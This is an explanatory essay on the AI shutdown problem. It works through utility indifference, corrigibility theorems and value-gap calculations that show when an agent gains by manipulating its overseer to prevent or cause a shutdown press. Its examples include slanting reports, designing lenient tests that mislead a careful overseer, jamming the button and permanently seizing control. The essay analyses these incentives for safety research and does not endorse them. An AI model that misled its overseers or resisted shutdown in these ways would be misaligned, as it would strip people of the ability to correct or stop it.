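# Why an AI Agent May Manipulate People over Its Own Shutdown, and How the Value Gap Sets the Strength of the Incentive

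## What are the two branches, and why would an agent care which one it ends up in?

The shutdown problem in AI safety is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when people press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This three-part formulation comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024). An agent could violate the second requirement by manipulating its overseer, the people who decide whether to shut it down. Manipulation here means influencing their decision by deception, pressure or other means that bypass informed judgement.

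Most software raises no such worry. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. It doesn't know that people could switch it off and could do nothing about it if it did, so whether it shuts down depends on what people want. Thornley contrasts it with an agent that understands it has an off-switch, has a goal to pursue, and can act in the wider world, for instance by copying itself to new servers or making promises and threats. What this agent wants partly determines whether it shuts down. Readers who object to saying that machines want things can substitute "what it acts as if it wants".

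### Expected utility and instrumental reasons

Most of the theory concerns agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has one of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

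The walker can want an umbrella just to stay dry, without caring about umbrellas themselves. A reason that comes from a further goal like this is an instrumental incentive.

Suppose the walker in the example could influence the weather. Without an umbrella, the walker would have a reason to prevent rain, because a dry walk is worth 10 and a wet one is worth 0. With an umbrella, the walker would have no reason to intervene, because both are worth 5. The walker therefore has an incentive to influence the weather only when rain and sunshine differ in value. Much of the theory of shutdown manipulation applies the same reasoning to whether a shutdown button is pressed.

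Shutdown usually makes a difference to an agent with a job, even if the agent has no survival instinct. Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture. Once turned off, the robot plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen has very low utility by its own scoring. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has a shorter version, which Thornley quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

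How far this generalises is in dispute. David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, may count against staying switched on. Showing that staying on serves one goal therefore doesn't show that the agent will try to stay on overall, unless we also assume something about its other goals and how much they weigh. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* partly offsets this point by finding that instrumental rationality biases even an agent with randomly drawn desires towards preserving those desires. Thorstad's point seems right, and it weakens the claim that nearly every capable agent will resist shutdown. It does much less to weaken the conditional claim that matters here, which is that if an agent expects more from continuing than from shutdown, all its goals considered, it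 has a reason to prefer continuing.

### From the detonator to corrigibility

The scenario behind the formal work comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). People have built an AI whose motivations they do not fully understand. They hope it will cooperate, but as insurance they keep someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first hint of defection. Armstrong observed that the AI could still misbehave, but would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person who would press it. His proposed solution, utility indifference, was to make the AI value detonation and non-detonation equally.

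Five years later, Armstrong co-wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which set the terms for most later work. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and lists four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell someone about them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

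Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to pursue the second of these in the obvious way, by subtracting points for deception. An agent that stands to gain from changing its programmers' beliefs still stands to gain after the penalty, so it has a reason to search for ways of changing them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They would rather not run that search, even if they expected it to fail. They therefore focus on incentives. They want an agent with no reason to manipulate, and regard an agent that has the reason but lacks the opportunity as a bad design.

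### Why a shutdown routine is not enough

For simple present-day programs, a few lines of code are enough to suspend the agent to disk when someone presses a button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article that shares its title with Armstrong's report, explains why this stops working for an agent that understands its own code.

Suppose an agent has only one utility function, the normal utility function $U_N$ that it maximises in ordinary operation. The agent can work out that the shutdown routine will one day run, and that afterwards it will achieve less of whatever $U_N$ rewards. If it can edit its code, deleting the routine scores higher under $U_N$ than keeping it, so the agent deletes it and may hide that the button no longer works. The agent treats the routine as a defect because the programmer added it without changing what the agent maximises.

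Having the routine install a new goal instead of halting the machine does not help. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider code that swaps one utility function for another when a button is pressed. Before the press, the agent still uses the first function to judge everything, including the swap, so it judges the swap to be a loss.

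The agent therefore has to count shutting down as a success when someone has pressed the button. This requires a second utility function and a rule for when each function applies.

### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues study this in a model with three steps.

The agent first takes an action, $a_1$. The overseer then either presses the shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent observes which ($o$) before taking a final action, $a_2$. For each possible first action, the agent estimates how likely the overseer would be to press the button. It works out which final action it would take in each case, then uses those plans to pick the first action with the highest expected utility.

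$U_N$ is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want. It may be wrong, which is why there is a button. The shutdown utility function, $U_S$, rewards shutting down; in the simplest version it gives one number if the final action is a shutdown and a lower number if it is anything else. The simplest way to join them is to let the button decide which applies:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if the overseer does not press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if the overseer presses} \end{cases}$$

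The continuing branch contains the futures in which the shutdown button is not pressed, scored by $U_N$, and the shutdown branch contains the futures in which it is pressed, scored by $U_S$.

This rule solves the earlier problem. An agent that maximises the joined function $U$ has no reason to resist its shutdown routine, because $U$ rewards shutting down once the button is pressed. According to Arbital's article, such an agent would write the routine itself if it found none in its code.

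Whether the rule does everything else the programmers need is another matter. Soares and colleagues list five requirements for a satisfactory $U$, which in plain words are these:

1. If the overseer presses the button, the agent has a reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or to get it pressed some other way.
4. When the agent builds helpers or successors, it has a reason to build only ones that obey shutdown commands too.
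5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) restates all five requirements, while Thornley's version condenses them to three and leaves out the helpers and successors. The third requirement is the one people have questioned. Thorstad drops it from his statement of the problem, reasoning that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

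The model takes $U_S$ as given, which the paper presenting it calls unrealistic. If the shutdown signal comes when an agent is halfway through constructing a building, it is unclear whether the agent should stop the cranes immediately, which might endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which might keep parts of it running for days. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) therefore splits the work into two tasks. The first is to find a function whose best attainable outcome really is a safe suspension, and not, say, a suspended original plus a hidden copy that carries on with the old goal. The second is to join that function to the normal one without giving the agent a reason to meddle with the switch. Manipulation of the overseer belongs to the second task, and it would arise even if the first were solved.

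Yudkowsky and Soares treat the button and the two neatly written utility functions as a simplification, like the perfect spheres and frictionless slopes of textbook physics. Nobody involved expects to build a real agent this way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone who cannot solve the simple version will not do better with the real one. They also somewhat regret the emphasis on shutdown. The button press is one yes-or-no observation that changes what the agent should pursue, and they think the same problem will arise for any agent that is supposed to learn its preferences by observing people.

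### Where the reason to steer comes from

The joined function meets the first requirement, but in almost every case it fails the second or the third. The failure occurs at the first step, when the agent looks ahead.

At that point the agent can estimate what each branch is worth. It expects utility $v_N$ in the continuing branch, given its first action, and $v_S$ in the shutdown branch. The value gap is the difference, $v_N - v_S$. For example, suppose a hypothetical agent runs a delivery service. $U_N$ counts parcels delivered, and $U_S$ gives 1 for powering down and 0 for anything else. If the agent expects to deliver 500 parcels in the continuing branch, $v_N$ is 500 and $v_S$ is 1.

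The programmers may never have meant 1 to stand for "as good as one parcel", and $U_S$ on its own carries no such meaning. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves every choice the same, so after a press the agent behaves the same whether $U_S$ assigns 1 or 1,000 to powering down. But the joined function puts both branches on a single scale, so the number affects which branch the agent prefers. The agent would much rather continue if the number is 1, and would much rather have someone press the button if it is 1,000. To make the agent indifferent, its designers would have to match the number to the value of the continuing branch, which depends on what the agent can achieve, and they will rarely know that in advance.

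*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal explanation of the 2015 paper, illustrates the incentive with a gambler who wins $100 with probability one sixth and $10 otherwise, for an expected $25. If the casino offers even odds on the same two prizes, the expected winnings rise to $55, and any gambler who wants money will accept. The two prizes correspond to the two branches, and an agent that can make the better branch more likely expects to gain by doing so. The same reasoning would apply if the event were something other than a shutdown.

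Soares and colleagues say such an agent has an incentive to "steer towards" one of the cases. They prove one theorem for each direction, showing that the agent will even give up some normal utility to steer if the reward for shutdown is low enough or high enough. The agent has a reason to prevent the press if the continuing branch is worth more, and to cause it if the shutdown branch is worth more. Yudkowsky and Soares note that frightening the user would be one way to cause the press.

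Joining the two functions thus changes what the agent has a reason to interfere with. An agent with $U_N$ alone has an incentive to remove the shutdown routine, whereas an agent with the joined function keeps the routine, obeys it, and gains nothing by ignoring a press that has already happened. It can still gain by changing the odds of the press. It might do that by jamming the button or, since the press is the overseer's decision in the model, by changing the overseer's mind.

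## How strong is the incentive, and what sets its strength?

An agent that tries to change the odds of a button press usually ends up with less of whatever $U_N$ rewards, because time spent persuading the overseer, for example, is time away from the task. Soares and colleagues' two theorems compare a manipulative action of this kind with an ordinary one, and the algebra in their proof also gives the exact point at which the agent starts to prefer manipulation.

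### Preventing a press

Suppose the agent can choose between an honest first action, which is the best one for its task, and a manipulative one that makes a press less likely. The choice depends on these numbers, all of them the agent's own estimates:

- $q$ is the chance that the overseer does not press if the agent acts honestly.
- $\delta$, the agent's influence, is how much manipulation adds to that chance.
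- $v_N$ is the value of the continuing branch if the agent acts honestly.
- $\chi$, the cost of manipulation, is how much lower that value is if the agent manipulates. The continuing branch is then worth $v_N^- = v_N - \chi$.
- $v_S$ is the value of the shutdown branch.

In the simplest version of $U_S$, $v_S$ is the number assigned to shutting down, whichever action the agent takes first. The lower number, assigned to refusing, doesn't affect the calculation because the agent always shuts down after the button is pressed. Lowering it further would therefore not deter manipulation.

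The expected utilities are:

$$\text{honest: } \; q\,v_N + (1-q)\,v_S$$

$$\text{manipulative: } \; (q+\delta)\,v_N^- + (1-q-\delta)\,v_S$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $\delta\,(v_N^- - v_S) - q\chi$. Manipulation therefore pays exactly when

$$\delta\,(v_N^- - v_S) > q\,\chi.$$

The left side is the extra chance of continuing, multiplied by how much more continuing is then worth than shutdown. The right side is the value lost by manipulating in futures where the overseer would not have pressed the shutdown button anyway.

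For example, let $v_N = 100$, $q = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.3$ and $\chi = 2$, and let shutdown be worth 0. The expected utility of honesty is 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the expected utility of manipulation is 0.8 × 98 = 78.4, so the agent manipulates.

Solving the inequality for $v_S$ gives Theorem 1. The agent prefers manipulation whenever

$$v_S < v_N^- - \frac{q\,\chi}{\delta}.$$

A low enough reward for shutdown will satisfy this condition as long as manipulation has some influence, however small, and no matter how much the agent loses by manipulating. In the example, the threshold for that reward is 98 − 3.3, or about 94.7.

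We can also hold $v_S$ fixed and ask what is the most the agent would pay:

$$\chi_{\max} = \frac{\delta}{q+\delta}\,(v_N - v_S)$$

With shutdown worth 0, this comes to 37.5. The agent would give up more than a third of what it hopes to achieve in order to raise its chance of continuing from 50% to 80%. The amount is proportional to the value gap.

The fraction in front of the gap depends on how likely the overseer already is to press the button. If the agent thinks the overseer will almost certainly press, with $q = 0.05$, it would accept a loss of up to 86 on the task in exchange for the same influence of 0.3. If $q = 0.99$, manipulation can add at most 0.01 to the chance of continuing, and the agent would accept a loss of no more than 1. The incentive is strongest when the overseer is most inclined to press, which is presumably when the button matters most. Because $U_S$ ignores how the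 task went, the agent bears the loss only in futures where it continues, so an agent that expects a press has little to lose by manipulating.

Soares and colleagues warn that their condition does not define manipulation. An agent might put extra effort into making a helper program obey shutdown commands, and this might reassure the programmers enough that they don't press the button. That action meets the condition, because it gives up some normal utility and makes a press less likely, but nobody would object to it. Some manipulation may also fall outside the condition because the agent gives up no normal utility. The theorem is about one action that is manipulative and does give up normal utility, which is enough to show that a badly chosen $v_S$ can reward manipulation.

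### Causing a press

Soares and colleagues describe the proof of Theorem 2 only as "symmetric" to the first, but it is short enough to write out. The manipulative action now lowers the chance of continuing from $q$ to $q - \delta$, again at a cost of $\chi$. Its expected utility is $(q-\delta)\,v_N^- + (1-q+\delta)\,v_S$, which exceeds that of honesty exactly when

$$\delta\,(v_S - v_N^-) > q\,\chi.$$

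A high enough $v_S$ always satisfies this. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 98 + 3.3, or about 101.3. If shutdown were worth 150, honesty would yield 125 and causing a press 139.6.

The thresholds are at different distances from 100, the value of continuing. Shutdown has to be worth 5.3 less than continuing before the agent will try to prevent a press, but only 1.3 more before it will try to cause one. This is because the agent bears the penalty for manipulating only if it continues, which happens 80% of the time when it tries to prevent the press and 20% of the time when it tries to cause it.

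The casino in *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* shows the first of these. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 should accept a cut in the larger prize to $90 if it raises the chance of winning that prize to 75%, because the expected winnings rise from $55 to $70. The gambler's cut reduces the prize they are trying to win, whereas an agent that wants to be shut down takes the cut in the outcome it is trying to avoid, where the shutdown button isn't pressed. If the agent could make the press certain, it would never incur that loss.

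### The range in which neither pays

When $v_S$ lies between about 94.7 and 101.3, neither kind of manipulation in the example is worth its cost. In general, the range is

$$v_N - \chi\left(\frac{q}{\delta}+1\right) \;\le\; v_S \;\le\; v_N + \chi\left(\frac{q}{\delta}-1\right).$$

Soares and colleagues suggest setting the reward for shutdown equal to the highest normal utility the agent could get without a press, which is 100 here. In a footnote, they add that a value close to this may be enough if manipulation takes a lot of effort, but that it has to be closer if manipulation takes less. This follows from the formula, where both ends of the range differ from $v_N$ by a multiple of $\chi$ and so approach $v_N$ as $\chi$ falls to zero. The table keeps $v_N$ at 100 and $q$ at 0.5.

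| Influence ($\delta$) | Cost ($\chi$) | Agent pays to prevent a press if $v_S$ is below | Agent pays to cause a press if $v_S$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 94.7 | 101.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 98.7 | 100.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 100.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 78 | 118 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 96 | 100 |

More influence also narrows the range, though not to a point.

A capable agent would have many ways to influence its overseer, and $v_S$ would have to be in the safe range for all of them. The effective method that loses the agent the least value would set the limits. If that method is leaving one awkward fact out of a progress report, the agent may lose almost nothing by using it, and the designers would then have to set $v_S$ almost exactly equal to $v_N$, usually without knowing $v_N$ in advance.

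A tiny gap leaves the agent little to gain from manipulation. At a cost of 0.1 and a gap of 1, manipulation raises its expected utility by only about 0.2. A strict maximiser would still manipulate, but a modest reason to be honest would outweigh the gain.

### Why the size of the gap means little on its own

The designers in the example could just as well have set the shutdown reward to 97 or 150 instead of 0. An agent with a shutdown reward of 0 would sacrifice other gains to prevent the press, one with 97 would leave the button alone, and one with 150 would sacrifice other gains to cause the press. Engineers could not distinguish the three agents by pressing the button and watching them shut down.

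Changing the units of $U_N$ has a similar effect. Suppose the designers multiply it by ten. The agent pursues its task exactly as before, but $v_N$ is now 1,000 and $\chi$ is 20. A shutdown reward of 97, which used to be safe, is far below the new threshold of about 947. Multiplying both functions by ten would have changed nothing.

To judge whether a value gap of 50 is large, we therefore have to compare it with what the agent loses by manipulating, measured in the same units. In the example, the agent has a net gain from preventing a press when the gap is more than 2.7 times that loss, whatever the units.

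### Luck and progress

Even if the designers made shutdown worth exactly as much to the agent as normal operation, the two values would not stay equal. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now expects much more normal utility, so it has a reason to prevent a press. If it suffers a loss instead, it has a reason to cause one. In the running example, suppose shutdown is worth exactly 100. If good news raises $v_N$ to 150, preventing a press is worth 13.4 to the agent, after costs. If bad news lowers $v_N$ to 60, causing a press is worth 11.6.

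*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives an example in which new information creates the incentive. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, so it is worth $50 on average. A red box holds exactly $50. The player gets the red box if someone presses a button and the blue box otherwise, and at first has no reason to care which. When the player sees the coin, the blue box's expected value changes to $100 or $0, while the red box is still worth $50. The player now wants someone to press the button if the coin shows tails, and wants nobody to press it if the coin shows heads. Utility indifference is an attempt to address this by adjusting the shutdown reward as the agent's prospects change.

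Steady progress can also widen the gap. In the joined function, $U_S$ alone scores the shutdown branch, so normal utility the agent has already earned counts only if nobody presses the button. Suppose the delivery agent from the earlier example has delivered 490 of its 500 parcels. A press would prevent only ten deliveries, yet the agent's score would drop from 500 to 1. The agent therefore has as strong a reason to avoid shutdown near the end of the job as at the beginning. A designer could avoid this by letting the agent keep credit for finished work in both branches, so that only future work would affect the incentive.

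### Patience

In most models of agents that act over many steps, the agent keeps the rewards it has earned. It receives a reward at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a reward $n$ steps away counts for $\gamma^n$ of its full value. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value if $\gamma = 0.99$, but less than 0.003% if $\gamma = 0.9$.

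One unit of reward per step, continuing forever, is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is 10 for an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 for one with $\gamma = 0.99$ (the agent in the running example) and 1,000 for one with $\gamma = 0.999$. If shutdown is worth 0 and the odds stay the same, the three agents would give up as much as 3.75, 37.5 and 375 units of reward to prevent a press, even though they all do the same job for the same reward. If shutdown is worth 100, the first agent prefers shutdown, the second is indifferent and the third strongly prefers to continue. The discount factor can therefore determine the direction of the incentive as well as its strength.

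Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how much an agent would pay to remove a continuing risk of shutdown. The agent earns one unit per step, and at each step there is a probability $p$ that people shut it down for good, after which it earns nothing. At any point it can seize control permanently. This uses up one step and costs a further amount $C$, but removes the risk. Seizing control is worthwhile when $C$ is below

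$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The first term is the value of a secure future starting at the next step, and the second is the value of continuing under the risk. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% risk per step, the limit is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 10% risk per step, it would give up only about 3.74, even though the risk is ten times higher.

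Those two cases differ in both patience and risk. If we keep the risk at 1% and change only $\gamma$ in Saklakov's formula, patience has a much larger effect. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit on $C$ is slightly below zero, so the agent would not act even if $C$ were zero, because acting still uses up a step. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the limit is about 908. An agent that leaves the risk in place expects to last about a hundred steps, which are worth at most 100 however patient it is, while the value of a future without the risk grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

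Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted agent will confront people by default unless alignment or institutions prevent it. The formula can't establish this, because the answer depends on numbers nobody has measured. The model also assumes that seizing control always works and that there is always more reward to earn. If the job had only ten steps left and nothing counted after that, even a perfectly patient agent would have at most 10 units of reward to protect. Giving agents tasks that end may therefore limit the gap more reliably than adjusting their patience.

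Many different goals can fit an agent's good behaviour in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) find that as the agent becomes more patient (its discount factor rises), a larger share of these goals favour avoiding shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. To turn this share into a probability, they assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals. Thorstad rejects this assumption. He argues that agents learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. Krakovna and Kramár themselves list the assumption as a simplification, so we can infer little from the share of goals alone about how likely a real agent is to resist shutdown. The effect of patience on the value gap does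 not depend on this assumption.

### Thornley's patience theorem

The argument so far has relied on expected utility and a particular way of discounting, but Thornley proves a result about patience that needs neither. The result answers a natural objection to his first theorem, which says roughly that agents act on any preference they have about the button. That theorem assumes manipulation takes no time or energy. In reality it takes both, and one might hope that this would be enough to deter the agent.

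He represents a history by the utility the agent gets at each timestep, ending with "shutdown" if someone presses the button. The theorem has four general conditions:

- **Option set independence:** the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- **Pareto indifference:** the agent is indifferent between two histories if they have the same utility at every timestep and the press comes at the same time.
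- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Completeness:** given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

The remaining condition is patience. In a history where a patient agent gets $i$ at an earlier step and $j$ at a later one, it would give up $e$ at the earlier step to gain $ke$ at the later one. It would also turn down an extra $e$ at the earlier step if taking it meant losing $le$ at the later one. The more patient the agent, the smaller $k$ and $l$ can be.

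We compare the original history, $\langle i, j\rangle$, with $\langle i, \text{shutdown}\rangle$, in which the agent gets $i$ and someone then presses the button. By completeness, there are three possibilities.

If the agent prefers to continue, it prefers $\langle i-e,\, j+ke\rangle$ to $\langle i, j\rangle$, and $\langle i, j\rangle$ to $\langle i, \text{shutdown}\rangle$. By transitivity, it prefers $\langle i-e,\, j+ke\rangle$ to $\langle i, \text{shutdown}\rangle$, so it will accept a loss of $e$ at the earlier step to avoid shutdown at the later one.

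If the agent prefers shutdown, it prefers $\langle i, \text{shutdown}\rangle$ to $\langle i, j\rangle$, and $\langle i, j\rangle$ to $\langle i+e,\, j-le\rangle$. It will therefore give up a gain of $e$ at the earlier step so that someone presses the button.

If the agent is indifferent between $j$ and shutdown, both conclusions follow. The earlier result that equal branches remove the reason to give anything up doesn't apply here, because the histories being compared are no longer equal. The agent that gives up $e$ gets $j + ke$ afterwards, which is better than the $j$ it regarded as equal to shutdown.

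Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent that discovers facts. Any reasonably useful agent of this kind would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it also places no value on an extra step in which it discovers nothing before shutting down, it will give up the 50 facts and use the resources it would have spent finding them to prevent a shutdown at the second step. A more patient agent would give up more facts.

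The theorem compares histories that are certain to happen, so in effect it assumes the agent has complete influence over the button. An agent with partial influence would give up less to manipulate people. In the running example, it would give up at most 37.5 for a gap of 100. Thornley claims only that the result "suggests" a willingness to spend resources on manipulation. Still, the result undermines the hope that the resources manipulation ordinarily takes will always be enough to deter it, because the patience that makes an agent useful also makes it willing to give up more.

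Designers could try to deter manipulation by training the agent to dislike it. In the running example, with shutdown worth 0, an aversion worth 40 points would be enough, since the agent will give up at most 37.5 points to manipulate. If the agent later finds an opportunity that raises the value of continuing to 200, it will give up as many as 75, and the same aversion no longer stops it. Thornley warns of this kind of failure, where an aversion strong enough in training may be too weak in deployment. He also thinks the agent might learn to avoid only the methods it was trained against, and a patient agent would be willing to give up a good deal to find others.

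The alternative is to reduce patience by giving agents less reward for later achievements. Thornley regards this as promising, but every reduction in patience makes the agent less useful. An agent with no patience cares only about the next timestep, which lasts no longer than a single action, and he expects that it would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". Any more patient agent will sacrifice something to manipulate the button, so designers would have to make sure that manipulation always required a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. That is hard to guarantee if a few misleading words to the overseer would be enough.

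## Why would the agent work on people's beliefs, and what must it believe about its own influence?

In the running example, manipulation raises the chance that the overseer does not press the button from 0.5 to 0.8. If a person decides whether to press the button, the agent can produce a shift like this by acting to change what the overseer believes, which then changes what the overseer does.

To put numbers on the steps, suppose the overseer ends up either reassured or worried. Honest behaviour leaves the overseer reassured with probability $r$, and manipulation raises this to $r'$. A reassured overseer leaves the button alone with probability $n_R$, and a worried one with probability $n_W$. The agent's influence is then

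$$\delta = (r' - r)\,(n_R - n_W).$$

If manipulation raises the chance of reassurance from 0.4 to 0.8, and reassurance raises the chance of not pressing from 0.2 to 0.95, the influence is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

The product is zero if either difference is zero. If an overseer relies only on measurements the agent cannot affect, the agent cannot change what they believe. The agent also cannot influence the decision of an overseer who switches it off every Friday regardless of what they think of it, but that overseer has stopped using their own judgement about when to intervene. In most oversight neither difference is zero, because people want to respond to what they learn about an agent, and much of that information comes from the agent itself.

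### Persuasion and sabotage

An agent could also avoid shutdown without changing anyone's beliefs. Soares and colleagues list disabling the shutdown code and physically blocking the button alongside psychological manipulation of the programmers. The agent's choice among these depends on what it would give up to do each and how likely each is to work.

In the running example, misleading the overseer has an expected utility of 78.4, compared with 50 for honesty. Suppose the agent could instead try to jam the button, at a loss of 10 in utility. A successful jam makes a press impossible, but an overseer who discovers a failed attempt always presses the button. If the jam works 60% of the time, its expected utility is 0.6 × 90 = 54, which is better than honesty but far worse than misleading the overseer. Jamming would have to work more than 87% of the time to be the agent's best option.

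These numbers are invented, and an agent that administers its own servers might find sabotage easier than persuasion. But many agents already communicate with their overseers as part of the job, so persuasion requires no new access. A slanted report that fails to convince the overseer may also not make them more suspicious, whereas a failed attempt at sabotage is hard to explain innocently.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) also expect a system that can influence people with little effort to have an incentive to do so in many settings, because its reward usually depends on what people do. They add that a longer horizon creates more opportunities. A recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but it might over many. An agent that writes weekly reports for the same overseer could likewise change the overseer's standards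 gradually.

### The agent's own estimate

The inequality uses the agent's estimate of its own influence, which may be wrong. If the agent believes it has no influence, the condition for manipulation becomes $0 > q\chi$. This is false whenever manipulation has a cost and there is some chance of continuing, however large the value gap is.

According to *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an agent has a control incentive only over things it can both affect and gain from. In the paper's example, a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but if the program cannot make that happen, the benefit does not affect how it plays.

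*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) connects this to intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were going to grow anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that, in its own model of the world, depend on its decision.

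An agent therefore has an incentive to manipulate its overseer even if it is mistaken in believing that it can influence the decision. Suppose the overseer decides entirely on the basis of a sensor log, but the agent thinks its written reports matter. It will slant the reports and lose some normal utility by doing so, without affecting the decision. An agent that wrongly believes it has no influence will report honestly, but only until it learns how much influence it has.

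The agent doesn't need to believe it has much influence. If shutdown is worth 0 to it and manipulation reduces its utility by 2, it will manipulate people once it believes it can shift the odds of shutdown by just over one percentage point. If shutdown were worth 94, it would have to believe it could shift them by more than 25 points.

### A test for the incentive

Designers often don't know these numbers, but they may know what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to look for incentives using a causal influence diagram, a graph with different kinds of node for the agent's decision, its utility and everything else that matters. Arrows show which nodes directly affect which others.

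An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$ if it matters to the agent how its decision affects $X$, apart from the decision's other effects. Formally, let $U_{X_d}$ be the agent's utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$, while the agent otherwise follows its best policy. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

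In the running example, the agent's best policy is to mislead the overseer, which gives an expected utility of 78.4. If misleading still lowers the agent's utility but the overseer decides as they would have after an honest report, the expected utility is 0.5 × 98 = 49. The difference comes entirely from the overseer's decision, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over that decision.

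Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a case where we can apply this test, in which a highly competent future chatbot is trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some people value these conversations and others don't. The chatbot can steer the conversation and so affect whether the user asks it to stop. It also decides whether to comply, and could open a new chat window instead.

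The path runs from how the chatbot steers the conversation to the user's request, then to the chatbot's response, to whether it shuts down, and finally to its reward. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers only one decision at a time, so to apply it we treat the chatbot's later response to each possible request as fixed. The user's request is on the path, and so are any of the user's beliefs that affect the request, so the chatbot may have a reason to influence both.

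If the chatbot always opened a new window, the user's request would not affect its reward, so it would have no reason to influence what the user asks for. An obedient agent can therefore have a stronger incentive to manipulate than a disobedient one, at least if nobody responds to disobedience by cutting the power.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. The incentive can still be zero, as it is when both branches have equal value. Everitt and colleagues note that the test cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and Carroll and colleagues add that a system may fail to act on an incentive because of insufficient training or limited ability. The test is more informative when there is no path, because the incentive then cannot exist if the diagram is correct.

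### How far can true evidence move a careful overseer?

Economists' standard model of persuasion suggests that an agent can have substantial influence even over an overseer who reasons well and knows that the agent is biased. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full result honestly.

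A complete investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

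Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* connects the model to worries about persuasive AI, and the model is easy to adapt to shutdown. Suppose the agent and the overseer both think a plan is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. The overseer will press the shutdown button unless they are at least 62.5% confident that the plan is harmless. The agent wants to continue in either case, and it chooses which tests to run.

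Thorough tests would reveal whether the plan is harmful, and the overseer would let the agent continue half the time. The agent can instead choose lenient tests that all harmless plans and 60% of harmful plans pass. The plan then passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. After a pass, the probability that it is harmless is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, and the overseer leaves the button alone. The agent has raised its chance of continuing from 0.5 to 0.8 without making a false statement, which is an influence of 0.3, the same as in the running example.

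Of the plans that go ahead, 37.5% are harmful, whereas thorough tests would have stopped every harmful plan. The lenient tests are worthless to the overseer. After a pass, pressing and not pressing are equally good for them on average, so they would do just as well by pressing every time.

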